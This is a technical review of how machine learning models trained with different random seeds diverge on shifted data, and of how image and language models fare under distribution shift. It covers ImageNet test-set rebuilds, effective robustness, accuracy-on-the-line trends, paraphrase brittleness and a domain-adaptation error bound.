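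The authors simulated an epidemic from these equations and fitted β and D to its early stage, so the fitted model had the right form. Parameters that matched the early data equally well still gave peaks that differed by orders of magnitude, and the forecast depended on the starting value of D in the fit. Epidemiologists reduce this uncertainty with outside information, such as studies of how long patients remain infectious.

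When random feature models and their training set are very large, two models with different random features have practically the same error on the training distribution. Yet a small shift in the average input, calculated to target one of the models, tripled that model's risk and hardly affected a model with independently drawn features. This is a worst case, because choosing the shift requires knowing the model's random features. But it shows that each model is vulnerable to a shift in its own particular direction, which can't be detected from its ordinary test score.

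A third example is the genetic risk score, which predicts a trait by adding up the effects of many genetic variants. Neighbouring variants often occur together, so researchers group them into clusters and keep one from each. The choice makes little difference within one population, but the chosen variant may only be a marker for the one that affects the trait. D'Amour and colleagues used data from the UK Biobank, a large British health study, to build 1,000 scores for pressure inside the eye, each with a different selection of variants. The scores performed about equally well on held-out British participants, but their performance varied much more on the group the study classed as "non-British". The rank correlation between performance in the two groups was only 0.135. A standard software tool's selection performed slightly better than most on the British participants, but no better than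 the others on the "non-British" group.

### Image and text models that differ only in seed

The same 2020 paper tested deep neural networks. The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the ImageNet collection of photographs, changing only the seed. They also fine-tuned (continued training on a new task) 30 copies of BiT, a larger classifier already trained on about 300 million images. They then stress-tested both models on artificially corrupted ImageNet pictures and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy in per cent, with the standard deviation across copies in brackets.

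| Test images | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Changed contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

Across copies of ResNet-50 trained with different seeds, the standard deviation of accuracy was 2.4 points on pixelated images, more than twenty times that on ordinary images (0.11 points before rounding). A copy's ranking on ordinary images was also almost useless for predicting its ranking on the corrupted ones. Still, the seed accounts for only a small part of the failure. Pixelation lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, and a copy one standard deviation above the average did only 2.4 points better.

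Models with similar average accuracy can also disagree on individual images. On ObjectNet, the accuracies of the ResNet-50 copies varied by only 0.2 points, but two copies gave different answers for 51 per cent of the images. On ordinary images of the same kinds of object, they disagreed on about 25 per cent.

Ten versions of a model for detecting eye disease performed similarly on the four camera types in their training data but differed more on a fifth. Versions of a skin condition classifier differed more in their accuracy on particular skin types than in their overall accuracy. However, some of these groups were small, and the variation seemed larger than chance would explain for only one skin type.

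Researchers trained the language model BERT five times and fine-tuned each version 20 times to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All 100 models scored between 83.4 and 84.4 per cent on the ordinary test. Their scores varied much more on sentence pairs designed to defeat shortcuts, such as assuming that one sentence follows from another because they share many words. The models also differed in how much they relied on stereotypes. When they were fine-tuned to rate the similarity of sentences, their accuracy hardly varied, but the correlation between a model's gender associations for occupations and the actual share of women in them ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

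The equally accurate predictors perform the same on held-out data from the training distribution, so this data cannot show which one will do best elsewhere. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) conclude in *Predicting is not Understanding* that choosing between them requires further assumptions or information. For example, if birds always appear in nature and cars always in cities, we cannot tell from the photographs whether the labels refer to the object or the background, as with the digits on coloured backgrounds discussed earlier.

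Teney and colleagues look for different ways of fitting the same data by training several models together, with a penalty that pushes them to depend on different features. When answering questions about pictures, three of their models gave the same answers on most of the training and validation data while relying on different parts of the images. The method can reveal alternatives that changing the random seed would miss, because ordinary training may lead to the same shortcut every time.

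### Language models trained with different seeds

Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, trained pairs of small image classifiers that were identical, including all their random choices, except for a small change to the parameters of one. Changing a single parameter at the start of training was enough to make the two end up as clearly different networks. The researchers tested this by averaging the two sets of parameters in various proportions, and the mixtures had a much higher loss than either network. The same changes had much less effect when made after the first 0.5 per cent of training.

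Fine-tuning was usually more stable than training from scratch. On some tasks, however, language models became more sensitive to small changes during fine-tuning after longer pretraining (the initial, general training).

The overall loss of a language model hardly depends on the seed. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) reports a standard deviation of 0.0027 across five seeds for a model with 50 million parameters. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports 0.0082 for a model with 300 million parameters and much less training text. Changing only the initial parameters gave 0.0076, and changing only the order of the data gave 0.0072. If the variances from these two sources added up, the combined standard deviation would be about 0.0105. The estimates are rough because each uses only five runs, but they are consistent with the account by Kwok and colleagues, in which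 one small disturbance already produces most of the variation.

Individual answers are much less stable than the loss. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) extended Pythia, a family of openly available language models of different sizes, to ten seeds at each of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters. At a given size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was generally consistent across seeds, apart from two runs at 410 million parameters whose loss had suddenly jumped during training. But the agreement between seeds on individual answers, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. If two models choose evenly among four options, a kappa of 0.5 means that they give the same answer to about 62 per cent of the questions.

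Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the full next-token distributions of the same models. Early in training, predictions from different seeds converged because all the models were mostly reproducing word frequencies. The predictions then diverged as the models began to use context, even though every model was improving. Later, the larger models' predictions slowly converged again, but those of the smallest never did. By the end of training, predictions for frequent words and grammatical words such as "the" were very similar across seeds, but predictions for rare words differed more than they had before training began. Rare words have little weight in an average over ordinary text, which helps explain how the loss can be so stable.

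Differences between seeds can be extreme when two rules fit the training data and give different answers only on the target distribution. In *Sometimes I am a Tree*, Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis (2024) trained small language models to turn statements into questions. All the training questions came from statements like "The boy has left", where the first auxiliary verb is also the main one, so moving either to the front gives the same question. For "The boy who hasn't eaten has left", only moving the main auxiliary gives a correct question.

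With each of 50 seeds, the models scored 100 per cent on new ambiguous sentences. On sentences that separate the rules, the runs that settled down ended near either 100 or 0 per cent, and others kept swinging between the rules during training. (All-or-nothing results of this kind also complicate forecasts of sudden gains in ability.)

Besides the questions, most of the models also learned to copy statements, and these statements affected whether they learned the correct rule. When none of the statements had a clause in the middle, like "who hasn't eaten", no seed learned the rule. When all of them did, most seeds learned it. Seeds disagreed most when the two kinds of statement were mixed. Agreement between seeds therefore didn't show that they had learned the rule, since they could all fail together.

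For *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026), Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the distances and other spatial relations between 5,175 cities, varying only the seeds. They then fine-tuned each model to calculate angles between cities, using examples in which the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. The final pretraining losses were within 5 per cent of each other, but after fine-tuning, accuracy on problems that mixed the two groups of cities ranged from 7 to 50 per cent.

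Choosing the model with the lowest loss would have helped little. Only 15 of the 278 models reached 30 per cent accuracy on the mixed problems, and 2 of those were among the 27 with the lowest loss, where one would expect one or two by chance. Choosing by accuracy on new problems of the familiar kind would not have helped either, because models that failed on the mixed problems did as well on the familiar kind as models that succeeded.

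Yang and Park traced the difference to the models' internal representations of the cities. When they supplied the true coordinates inside a model throughout training, accuracy on the mixed problems rose from 17 to 90 per cent. Shuffled coordinates did not help. Training a poor model's internal activity to resemble that of a good one also raised its accuracy, to about 28 per cent, but training it to match the good model's outputs did not. Two models can therefore give similar predictions on the training distribution while having different internal representations, and those representations affect what they learn next.

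The Pythia models showed a similar but smaller spread. They were trained on facts about invented people, cities and countries, then tested on questions that required combining two facts. Across ten seeds, accuracy ranged from 21 to 32 per cent for models with 160 million parameters and from 30 to 54 per cent for models with 410 million.

This variation also affects comparisons of training methods, because many studies run each method only once. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) examines whether language models benefit from training on artificial sequences before ordinary text. Across three seeds at 3 billion parameters, the average benefit on a set of standard tasks stayed between 1.7 and 1.9 points, but the estimated effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have suggested harm or benefit. *Physics of Language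 Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between eight seeds of a 1.3-billion-parameter model, even when the order of the training data stayed the same.

The usual margin of error for a benchmark score reflects only the limited number of questions, so it leaves out variation between fine-tuning runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), the margin was 3.4 points for a test of 1,000 questions, and that variation was about twice as large. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) found variances across five fine-tuning seeds that correspond to standard deviations of about 3.5 to 4.3 points on the least stable tasks.

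Mislabelled data can make the outcome even less predictable. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) describes three additional fine-tuning runs of the language model Llama-2 with 40 per cent of the labels flipped. One run lost no performance, one lost 11 per cent, and one collapsed completely. The authors suggest that this amount of noise is close to a threshold, where the random seed can determine whether performance collapses.

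### More data and larger models

In the example with two almost equal inputs, more data of the same kind helps slowly. With n training cases, half at each of the original inputs, the variance at (1, 0) is about 10,000σ²/n. It takes about 10,000 cases to reduce the variance to σ², which a single measurement at (1, 0) would achieve. If the two inputs were always exactly equal, more cases would not help.

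In *Scaling Laws for Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Rosso, Rossi and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly uncertainty falls in neural networks. They collected predictions from several versions of each network, for example by training it with different seeds or by randomly switching off parts of it. Entropy is higher the more evenly a prediction spreads its probability. Their measure of epistemic uncertainty is the entropy of the average prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. If one version gives "cat" 90 per cent and another gives it 10 per cent, the average is 50 per cent, and the measure is 0.693 − 0.325 = 0.368. If both versions gave it 50 per cent, the measure would be zero.

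In most of their experiments, the uncertainty fell as a power of the number of training cases. This held for image classifiers tested on both ordinary pictures and corrupted ones that were not in the training data. The uncertainty never became negligible, even with the largest training sets. The exponent varied unpredictably with the network and the training method, and in one combination of methods the uncertainty rose with more data. When they fine-tuned Phi-2, a pretrained language model, the uncertainty stayed flat however much fine-tuning data they used. They attribute this to the huge amount of text the model had already learned from.

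These measurements track disagreement, which can disappear while the uncertainty remains, as in Young's example of the hidden coin. A falling curve means that a different seed would change the prediction less, but the prediction could still be wrong.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Rosso and colleagues found that uncertainty fell slowly as one type of image classifier grew. The exponents were smaller than 0.2 in magnitude, so a tenfold increase in parameters reduced uncertainty by less than 37 per cent. For another type, uncertainty rose or stayed roughly flat, depending on how they measured it. In the 2020 tests by D'Amour and colleagues, the larger classifier was much more accurate than ResNet-50 on corrupted images. Its copies varied less than ResNet-50's on pixelated images but more on images with changed contrast. All the larger classifier's copies came from one pretrained model,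 so the comparison leaves out any variation from pretraining.

Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger language models agreed more closely across seeds on ordinary text. But in Yang and Park's experiment on combining facts, the gap between the best and worst seeds was 11 points at 160 million parameters and 24 points at 410 million. Larger models can therefore become more alike on the training distribution while still differing widely on a new task. Neither study tested models larger than 410 million parameters, which is far below the size of current commercial models. Training ten copies of a commercial model to compare seeds would be extremely expensive.

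## What tests of image and language models on shifted data have found

Scoring existing models on shifted data takes less compute than training many copies of a model. Researchers have done this with thousands of image classifiers and a smaller number of language models. The scores show how much a particular shift lowers accuracy, and whether a developer can predict a model's accuracy on shifted data from its accuracy on held-out cases from the training distribution.

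Most of the image results below date from 2019 to 2021, so their error rates can't be used to judge current models. The comparisons between different shifts are still useful because the researchers knew what the models had been trained on and could often change one factor at a time.

### Rebuilding a test set

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tried to make the shift as small as possible. They built new test sets for ImageNet (10,000 images) and CIFAR-10 (2,000 images) by repeating the original procedures. For ImageNet, they took photographs from the same website and about the same period, and gave paid online workers the same labelling task. They then tested models from about a decade of research on the new images.

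Every model lost accuracy, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 per cent. These drops are too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 10,000 images is at most about one point.

One possible cause was overuse of the old test images. Researchers had tuned their models against the same images for years, so high scores might partly have reflected a fit to those particular pictures. In that case the newest models, which had gone through the most tuning, should have lost the most. In fact they tended to lose the least. The new accuracies, in per cent, closely followed a straight line:

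ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 · old accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 · old accuracy − 72.7

Two CIFAR-10 models that scored 90 and 95 on the old test would score about 79 and 88 on the new one, so a lead of 5 points becomes about 8.5. The ranking of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of their candidate images, they recovered the old ImageNet accuracies almost exactly. *The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) cites a later estimate by Engstrom and colleagues, who found statistical biases in how the new ImageNet set was built. Correcting for these biases reduces the drop to 3.6 points.

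### Effective robustness

If better models do better on shifted data anyway, a fair test of a method for improving robustness has to allow for ordinary accuracy. Suppose a shift lowers one model's accuracy from 80 to 75 per cent and another's from 90 to 76. The second model is still slightly more accurate on the shifted data, but it has lost 14 points instead of 5. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore defined

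effective robustness = shifted accuracy − shifted accuracy expected from ordinary accuracy

The expected value comes from a line fitted to standard models, so a model on the line has an effective robustness of zero. A method can raise effective robustness while making the model less accurate on both the original and the shifted data, so they also measured relative robustness, the change in accuracy on shifted data that the method produces.

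Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models in 213 test conditions. Some shifts were natural, meaning the test images were unmodified photographs or video frames, and others were synthetic, such as added noise or simulated fog. When the natural shift came from a new way of collecting the images, most methods meant to improve robustness left the models on or near the line. The main exception was training on much larger and more varied collections of images, but the gains were small. Three of the best such models lay 1.1 to 2.1 points above the line, while another, trained on 300 million images, lay 0.2 points below it. Training on random subsets of ImageNet lowered accuracy but did not move models off the line.

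Robustness to synthetic corruptions also poorly predicted robustness on real photographs. Its correlation with effective robustness on the new ImageNet images of Recht and colleagues was only 0.24. These findings suggested that the main way to improve accuracy on shifted data was to improve ordinary accuracy, and that success on artificially distorted images was weak evidence of robustness on real ones.

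### Four new datasets and four methods

Hendrycks and colleagues disputed both conclusions. They argued that existing test sets changed several things at once, such as the time, the camera and the location, which made it hard to tell what a method helped with. They introduced four new datasets:

- ImageNet-R ("renditions") has 30,000 paintings, cartoons, toys, sculptures, tattoos and other depictions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. The creators of ImageNet had told their annotators to leave such images out. The shapes stay recognisable, but the textures change.
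- StreetView StoreFronts has photographs of shops, which a model sorts into 20 types of business. The 200,000 training images come from the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all taken with a new camera system. Each test set changes only the year, the camera or the country.
- DeepFashion Remixed has photographs of clothing. Eight test sets each change one aspect of the picture, such as the size of the garment, how much of it is hidden, the viewpoint or the zoom.
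- Real Blurry Images has 1,000 naturally blurred photographs, for checking whether artificial blur is a good substitute for the real thing.

The researchers used these datasets to test four hypotheses about what improves robustness: larger models, self-attention (which helps a network relate distant parts of an image), pretraining on more labelled images, and data augmentation (which adds altered copies of the training images). One augmentation method, AugMix, combines simple random changes to the picture. The researchers also developed their own, DeepAugment, which passes each image through a second neural network while randomly disturbing that network's parameters and internal signals. The resulting image is distorted in complex ways but still recognisable.

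The table gives error rates in per cent for ImageNet-R, where lower is better, and mean average precision (mAP) for DeepFashion Remixed, where higher is better. The first column covers ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes as ImageNet-R. The last column shows the average over the eight shifted test sets.

| Model | Ordinary error | ImageNet-R error | Fashion, ordinary mAP | Fashion, shifted mAP |
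|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 7.9 | 63.9 | 77.6 | 55.1 |
| ResNet-152 (larger) | 6.8 | 58.7 | 80.0 | 57.1 |
| ResNet-50 with self-attention | 7.0 | 63.2 | 77.4 | 55.3 |
| ResNet-50 with more pretraining | 7.0 | 62.8 | 80.8 | 58.3 |
| ResNet-50 with AugMix | 7.1 | 58.9 | 80.4 | 57.3 |
| ResNet-50 with DeepAugment | 7.5 | 57.8 | 79.7 | 56.3 |
| ResNet-50 with both augmentations | 8.0 | 53.2 | – | – |

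On ImageNet-R, the error of ResNet-50 was eight times its ordinary error. Adding self-attention reduced the ImageNet-R error by only about one percentage point, as did pretraining on about ten times as many labelled images. The larger network reduced it by 5.2 points. The two augmentation methods together reduced it by 10.7 points, but the model still misclassified more than half of the images. Adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the model, gave the smallest gap between ordinary and shifted error, but this was because it raised the ordinary error to 25.1 per cent. It also raised the error on ImageNet-R, to 68.6 per cent.

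On the storefront images, ResNet-50's error rose sharply only when the country changed. It was 27.2 per cent on ordinary test images, 28.6 per cent with the old camera, and 27.7 and 28.3 per cent for the two earlier years, but 56.7 per cent in France. AugMix lowered the error in France only to 55.4 per cent, and DeepAugment raised it to 59.1 per cent. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that French shopfronts and buildings look noticeably different, but they found no consistent visible sign of the camera or the year. They could keep each version of the dataset for only 30 days, so they tested only augmentation on it. The experiment therefore does not show whether a larger or better pretrained model would have done better in France.

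On DeepFashion Remixed, ResNet-50 scored lowest on small garments (39.4 mAP) and heavily hidden ones (41.2 mAP). None of the methods did much to close the gap between scores on ordinary and shifted data. More pretraining raised both by 3.2 points.

Every method that had helped with artificial corruptions also helped with the real blurry photographs, but no method helped on all the shifts. Larger networks also did better on the artificial corruptions, with a standard corruption error score falling from 80.6 at 50 layers to 74.0 at 152 layers and 68.5 at 500 layers.

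### Does ordinary accuracy decide shifted accuracy?

The last row of the table is the best counterexample to the claim that accuracy on ordinary photographs fully determines accuracy on shifted data. The ResNet-50 with both augmentation methods had a slightly higher error than the plain ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs (8.0 per cent against 7.9), yet it made far fewer errors on ImageNet-R. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts shifted accuracy but does not fully determine it, and that methods that help with synthetic distortions can also help with natural shifts.

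The analysis of ImageNet-R in the published version of the paper by Taori and colleagues largely confirms these measurements. The combination of DeepAugment and AugMix had an effective robustness of 11.2 points. One adversarially trained model reached 22.7 points and was also 5.7 points more accurate on ImageNet-R than the same model without adversarial training. But the largest value, 29.1 points, came from a model trained on extra data, which Taori and colleagues regarded as consistent with the pattern on their other datasets.

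By then the two groups disagreed mainly about which shifts were typical, and less about the numbers. ImageNet-R mainly changes texture, so augmentation that distorts texture helps there, but it does little for images of French shopfronts. On DeepFashion Remixed, improvements on shifted data mostly matched improvements on ordinary data, much as Taori and colleagues would have predicted. The evidence supports the view that accuracy on ordinary data is a good predictor of accuracy under many shifts, though a method can beat the prediction when it targets whatever the shift changes. Yu and colleagues add that no algorithm has brought large improvements across different kinds of shift, and they recommend finding out where a given model works and where it fails.

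### Where the linear trend holds

In *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues looked for linear trends in a much wider range of cases. They trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to older methods such as nearest neighbours, and plotted each model's accuracy on shifted data against its accuracy on unshifted data.

They first converted each accuracy with the probit function, which gives the number of standard deviations above the mean below which that percentage of a normal distribution lies. An accuracy of 50 per cent becomes 0, 84 per cent about 1 and 97.7 per cent about 2. This stretches differences near 100 per cent, where a straight line fitted to plain percentages would eventually predict accuracies above 100 per cent. The table gives R², the share of the variation in shifted accuracy that a straight line accounts for.

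| Training data | Shifted test data | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | A rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | The new ImageNet images of Recht and colleagues | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | Simulated fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Satellite images, 2016–2018, worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new locations, pretrained models | 0.881 |
| Wildlife cameras | Cameras at new locations, models trained from scratch | 0.536 |
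| CIFAR-10 | Random noise, the same in every direction | 0.44 |

When models' ordinary and shifted accuracies fell close to a line, changing a model's size, regularisation, length of training or amount of training data (from 1 to 80 per cent of CIFAR-10) moved it along the line but not away from it. A developer who has such a line can forecast a new model's shifted accuracy without any labelled data from the target distribution. Even when the forecast is precise, the shifted accuracy it predicts is usually well below the model's ordinary accuracy.

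The noise result fits the theory of linear trends described earlier, in which the effect of a shift depends on how it changes the variance in each direction. When Miller and colleagues gave the noise the same pattern of variances and correlations as the images, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93.

The researchers found no precise linear relationship between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on images from a new hospital for Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images used to detect breast cancer. Models with an ordinary accuracy of 95 per cent scored anywhere from about 50 per cent, which is chance level, to 95 per cent on the new hospital's images. Differences between random seeds contribute to this spread, but it remained when the researchers averaged each model over ten training runs. Strong data augmentation reduced the spread but did not remove it.

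### When better models do worse

Accuracy can also rise on ordinary data while falling on shifted data. This can happen when the shift reverses a spurious correlation, which is a link between the label and a misleading clue, such as the background colours of the digits discussed earlier. The more a model relies on such a clue, the better it may do on ordinary data and the worse it does on shifted data.

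Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, tested 1,000 models on the Camelyon17 images. They made the models by retraining the last layer of ten pretrained networks, using ten seeds for each and one to ten passes through the data. Among models built on the same pretrained network, those with higher ordinary accuracy usually did worse on images from a new hospital. The trend became much clearer when they added a penalty that pushed models to rely on different features. They also found inverse trends, to varying degrees, in four of five other datasets.

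Earlier studies had missed these trends, partly because they compared finished models of different designs. When Teney and colleagues kept only the models trained for ten passes and plotted all the pretrained networks together, the inverse trend was no longer visible, and the models had similar ordinary accuracy but widely varying shifted accuracy. Where the inverse trend holds, a developer who keeps the version with the highest ordinary accuracy will discard the best version for the target distribution.

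How far accuracy falls depends on whether the link between a misleading feature and the label changes. Hu, Sang and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding and Testing Generalization of Deep Networks on Out-of-Distribution Data*, trained six networks to classify celebrities' faces as male or female. When they trained the networks only on people with blond or black hair and tested them on people with other hair colours, average accuracy fell from 97.9 to 87.8 per cent. When hair colour was correlated with the label in training and this correlation changed in the test, accuracy fell from 99.1 to 28.3 per cent, well below chance. In a similar experiment with coloured digits, accuracy fell from 97.6 to 0.3 per cent.

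Of the six networks, the one with the lowest ordinary accuracy on the faces had the second-highest accuracy after the link changed. However, their ordinary accuracies differed by at most 1.1 points, so this is weak evidence about rankings in general.

Mislabelled training data can reverse the trend too. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the geographical region was a misleading clue to the label. With correct labels, accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data rose together. With 50 per cent label noise, the two were inversely related when training continued until the networks fitted every label. When training stopped before that point, they rose together again, though less closely.

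To fit a wrong label, a model has to use details that are irrelevant to the task. Relying on these details may do little harm until a shift changes them. In experiments with a simple linear model, Sanyal and colleagues found that more data with the same rate of wrong labels raised accuracy on ordinary data but lowered it on shifted data. A larger dataset contains more wrong labels, and the model uses more irrelevant details to memorise them.

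Models with better ordinary accuracy can do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on some groups of examples within it. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for such groups, using some models to find them and others to check them. For classifiers of chest X-rays, the correlation between ordinary and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over about 71,000 images from a new source, but −0.60 on a selected 55,000 of those images (77 per cent). Models that had improved overall did worse on patients with certain conditions, including diseases of the lining around the lungs.

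The two correlations are compatible because a correlation does not measure how far accuracy changes. If accuracy falls by one point on 77 per cent of the images and rises by ten points on the rest, overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

The correlation stayed positive in randomly chosen groups of images and was only weakly positive in the images that models most often got wrong, so general difficulty does not explain the reversal. The size of the hidden group varied widely. In a test that moved from photographs, paintings and cartoons to sketches, the largest group with a clear reversal contained only about 6 per cent of the images.

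Such failures are hard to notice without labels from the target distribution. Several methods try to estimate accuracy on unlabelled target data, for example from how confident a model is or how often several models agree. *ODP-Bench* (2025) compared these methods and found that they failed on datasets with strong spurious correlations. When it split a dataset in a way that did not involve such correlations, the estimates ranked models reasonably well.

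### When the training data already cover the shift

In experiments by Hendrycks and colleagues, a network called ResNeXt-101 showed the largest improvement on ImageNet-R. Its error was 57.5 per cent when trained on ImageNet alone, and 24.2 per cent when pretrained on about a billion Instagram images with their hashtags as labels.

The authors did not treat this result as strong evidence that more data makes a model robust. People post many drawings, cartoons and other renditions on Instagram, so the pretrained network had probably seen a large number of them. The authors had no access to the pretraining images, so they could not determine whether ImageNet-R was a distribution shift for this network at all. The pretraining in the table above was the more controlled comparison, and it had hardly helped.

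Whether a test is out of distribution therefore depends on the model's training data as well as on the test. The same 30,000 pictures can be far outside one model's training distribution and well inside another's.

Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet improved accuracy on both ordinary and shifted satellite images, but the linear relationship between the two accuracies was the same as for models trained from scratch. On wildlife photographs, pretrained models followed a different linear relationship. They suggest that this is because ImageNet shows animals from many angles missing from the wildlife training photographs, whereas satellite images are always taken from above, so models gain little from seeing other angles.

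ImageNet models that had not been trained on CIFAR-10 also lost accuracy between its original test set and the rebuilt one, but less than models trained on CIFAR-10 did. This suggests that part of the usual drop comes from fitting the old data too closely and part from the new images being harder.

It is often impossible to say which tests are out of distribution for a language model trained on much of the public web. Yu and colleagues list the leakage of test data through pretraining among the unsolved problems of evaluation. A high score on a test that was once difficult may mean that the model generalises well, or that its training text now includes similar material. The difference may not matter to someone who wants to use the model on that kind of material, but it matters a great deal for predicting how the model will do on something that is rare or absent on the web.

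### Language and multimodal models

Early tests on language models gave mixed results on whether larger models are more robust. In *Are Sample-Efficient NLP Models More Robust?*, Liu, Kumar and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned five sizes of BERT on three tasks and tested them on other datasets for the same tasks. They compared models at equal accuracy on the original datasets, to separate robustness from general improvement. Larger models were more robust on average at judging whether a review was positive or negative, but not at judging whether one sentence follows from another or at finding the answer to a question in a passage.

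Averages again hid differences between test sets. Among models trained on single sentences from film reviews, larger ones were more accurate on such sentences but no better on whole reviews. Increasing the pretraining text from 10 million to 1 billion tokens improved average robustness on the first two tasks but not on question answering.

Some harder versions of a test measure only a temporary weakness. Taori and colleagues discuss ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that its creators chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models weaker than ResNet-50 scored close to chance. Above that level, each extra point on ImageNet brought at least 8 points on ImageNet-A, so the gap closed quickly. Progress was also fast on Swag, a test of common sense about everyday situations. Its creators removed questions that existing models could answer, and the best model then scored 59 per cent, compared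 with 85 per cent for a human expert. Two months later, BERT scored 86 per cent.

Changed wording has remained a problem for longer. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 language models on factual and mathematical questions and on rewordings with the same meaning. They switched off random sampling, so any change in the answer came from the wording. The table gives results for six sizes of Qwen 3, a family of open models, on school mathematics problems. The second column of scores is the average accuracy over all wordings, including the original.

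| Parameters (billions) | Original wording (%) | All wordings (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 62.7 | 58.3 |
| 1.7 | 83.1 | 77.4 |
| 4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| 8 | 93.2 | 87.0 |
| 14 | 94.6 | 89.0 |
| 32 | 94.2 | 88.9 |

Larger models were far more accurate on every wording, but rewording lowered accuracy by about 4 to 6 percentage points at every size. It nearly doubled the largest model's error rate, from about 6 to 11 per cent. Some of the loss may come from rewordings that changed a question's meaning. Human annotators confirmed that the two versions had the same meaning in 92 to 98 per cent of the pairs they checked, depending on the dataset, and a few altered questions would lower the scores of both small and large models. Faghih and colleagues report that stricter checks did not change their conclusions.

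Individual answers changed much more than the averages, as they do between models trained with different seeds. For example, on a test of common misconceptions, the older model GPT-3.5 gained half a point of accuracy when the researchers replaced its answer to the original question with its most frequent result across the wordings, but the result changed for 16 per cent of the questions. Across all models and tests, this figure reached 23 per cent, and up to 47 per cent of questions had conflicting results across wordings.

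Many models that failed on the original question could answer at least one rewording of it. In these cases, the models failed because they did not retrieve the answer reliably. Having the model reword the question recovered some of the lost accuracy.

Other tests of wording broadly agree. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), two 7-billion-parameter models lost 6 to 10 points on reworded science questions. *RoParQ* (2025) found that consistency across wordings usually improves with size, although gaps remain. Faghih and colleagues also cite work by Lunardi and colleagues, in which rewording benchmark questions lowered scores significantly but largely preserved the models' ranking. Recht and colleagues found the same pattern with new photographs.

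The newest models that Faghih and colleagues tested were GPT-4.1 and Qwen 3, and developers have since released several stronger generations. *PersistBench* (2026) includes a small check on somewhat newer models. It measures how often an assistant misuses stored information about a user, for instance by bringing it into an unrelated conversation. When the researchers reworded 50 such cases, the failure rate went from 36 to 34 per cent for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, a net change of one case, and from 68 to 76 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, a net change of four. These totals suggest that wording was not the main cause of the failures, but the number of individual cases that switched between success and failure cannot be determined from them.

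Models that combine images and text still rely on spurious correlations. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two such models, with 7 and 11 billion parameters, on images containing misleading cues. As the share of these images in the training set grew, both models became more accurate on images with kinds of misleading cue absent from training, but less accurate on images without misleading cues. The authors suggest that the models may have learned new shortcuts in place of the old ones.

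## Methods for generalising to unseen distributions

Many training methods aim to limit the loss of accuracy under distribution shift. All of them depend on an assumption about how the target distribution resembles the training distribution. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) points out that nobody can test these assumptions in advance. Ordinary training also makes an assumption, namely that the two distributions are the same.

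### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, prove a limit on the target error of a classifier h that sorts inputs into two classes. Leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

target error of h ≤ training error of h + d/2 + λ

Training error here means the error on the whole training distribution. The distance d depends on the class of classifiers the developer is choosing from. Each pair in the class disagrees on some share of the training inputs and some share of the target inputs, and d is twice the largest difference between these two shares for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of training error and target error that any single classifier in the class can reach.

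To prove the bound, let h* be the classifier whose training and target errors add up to λ. The target error of h is at most the target error of h* plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on target inputs. That rate is at most d/2 higher than their rate of disagreement on training inputs, which is at most the sum of their training errors. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

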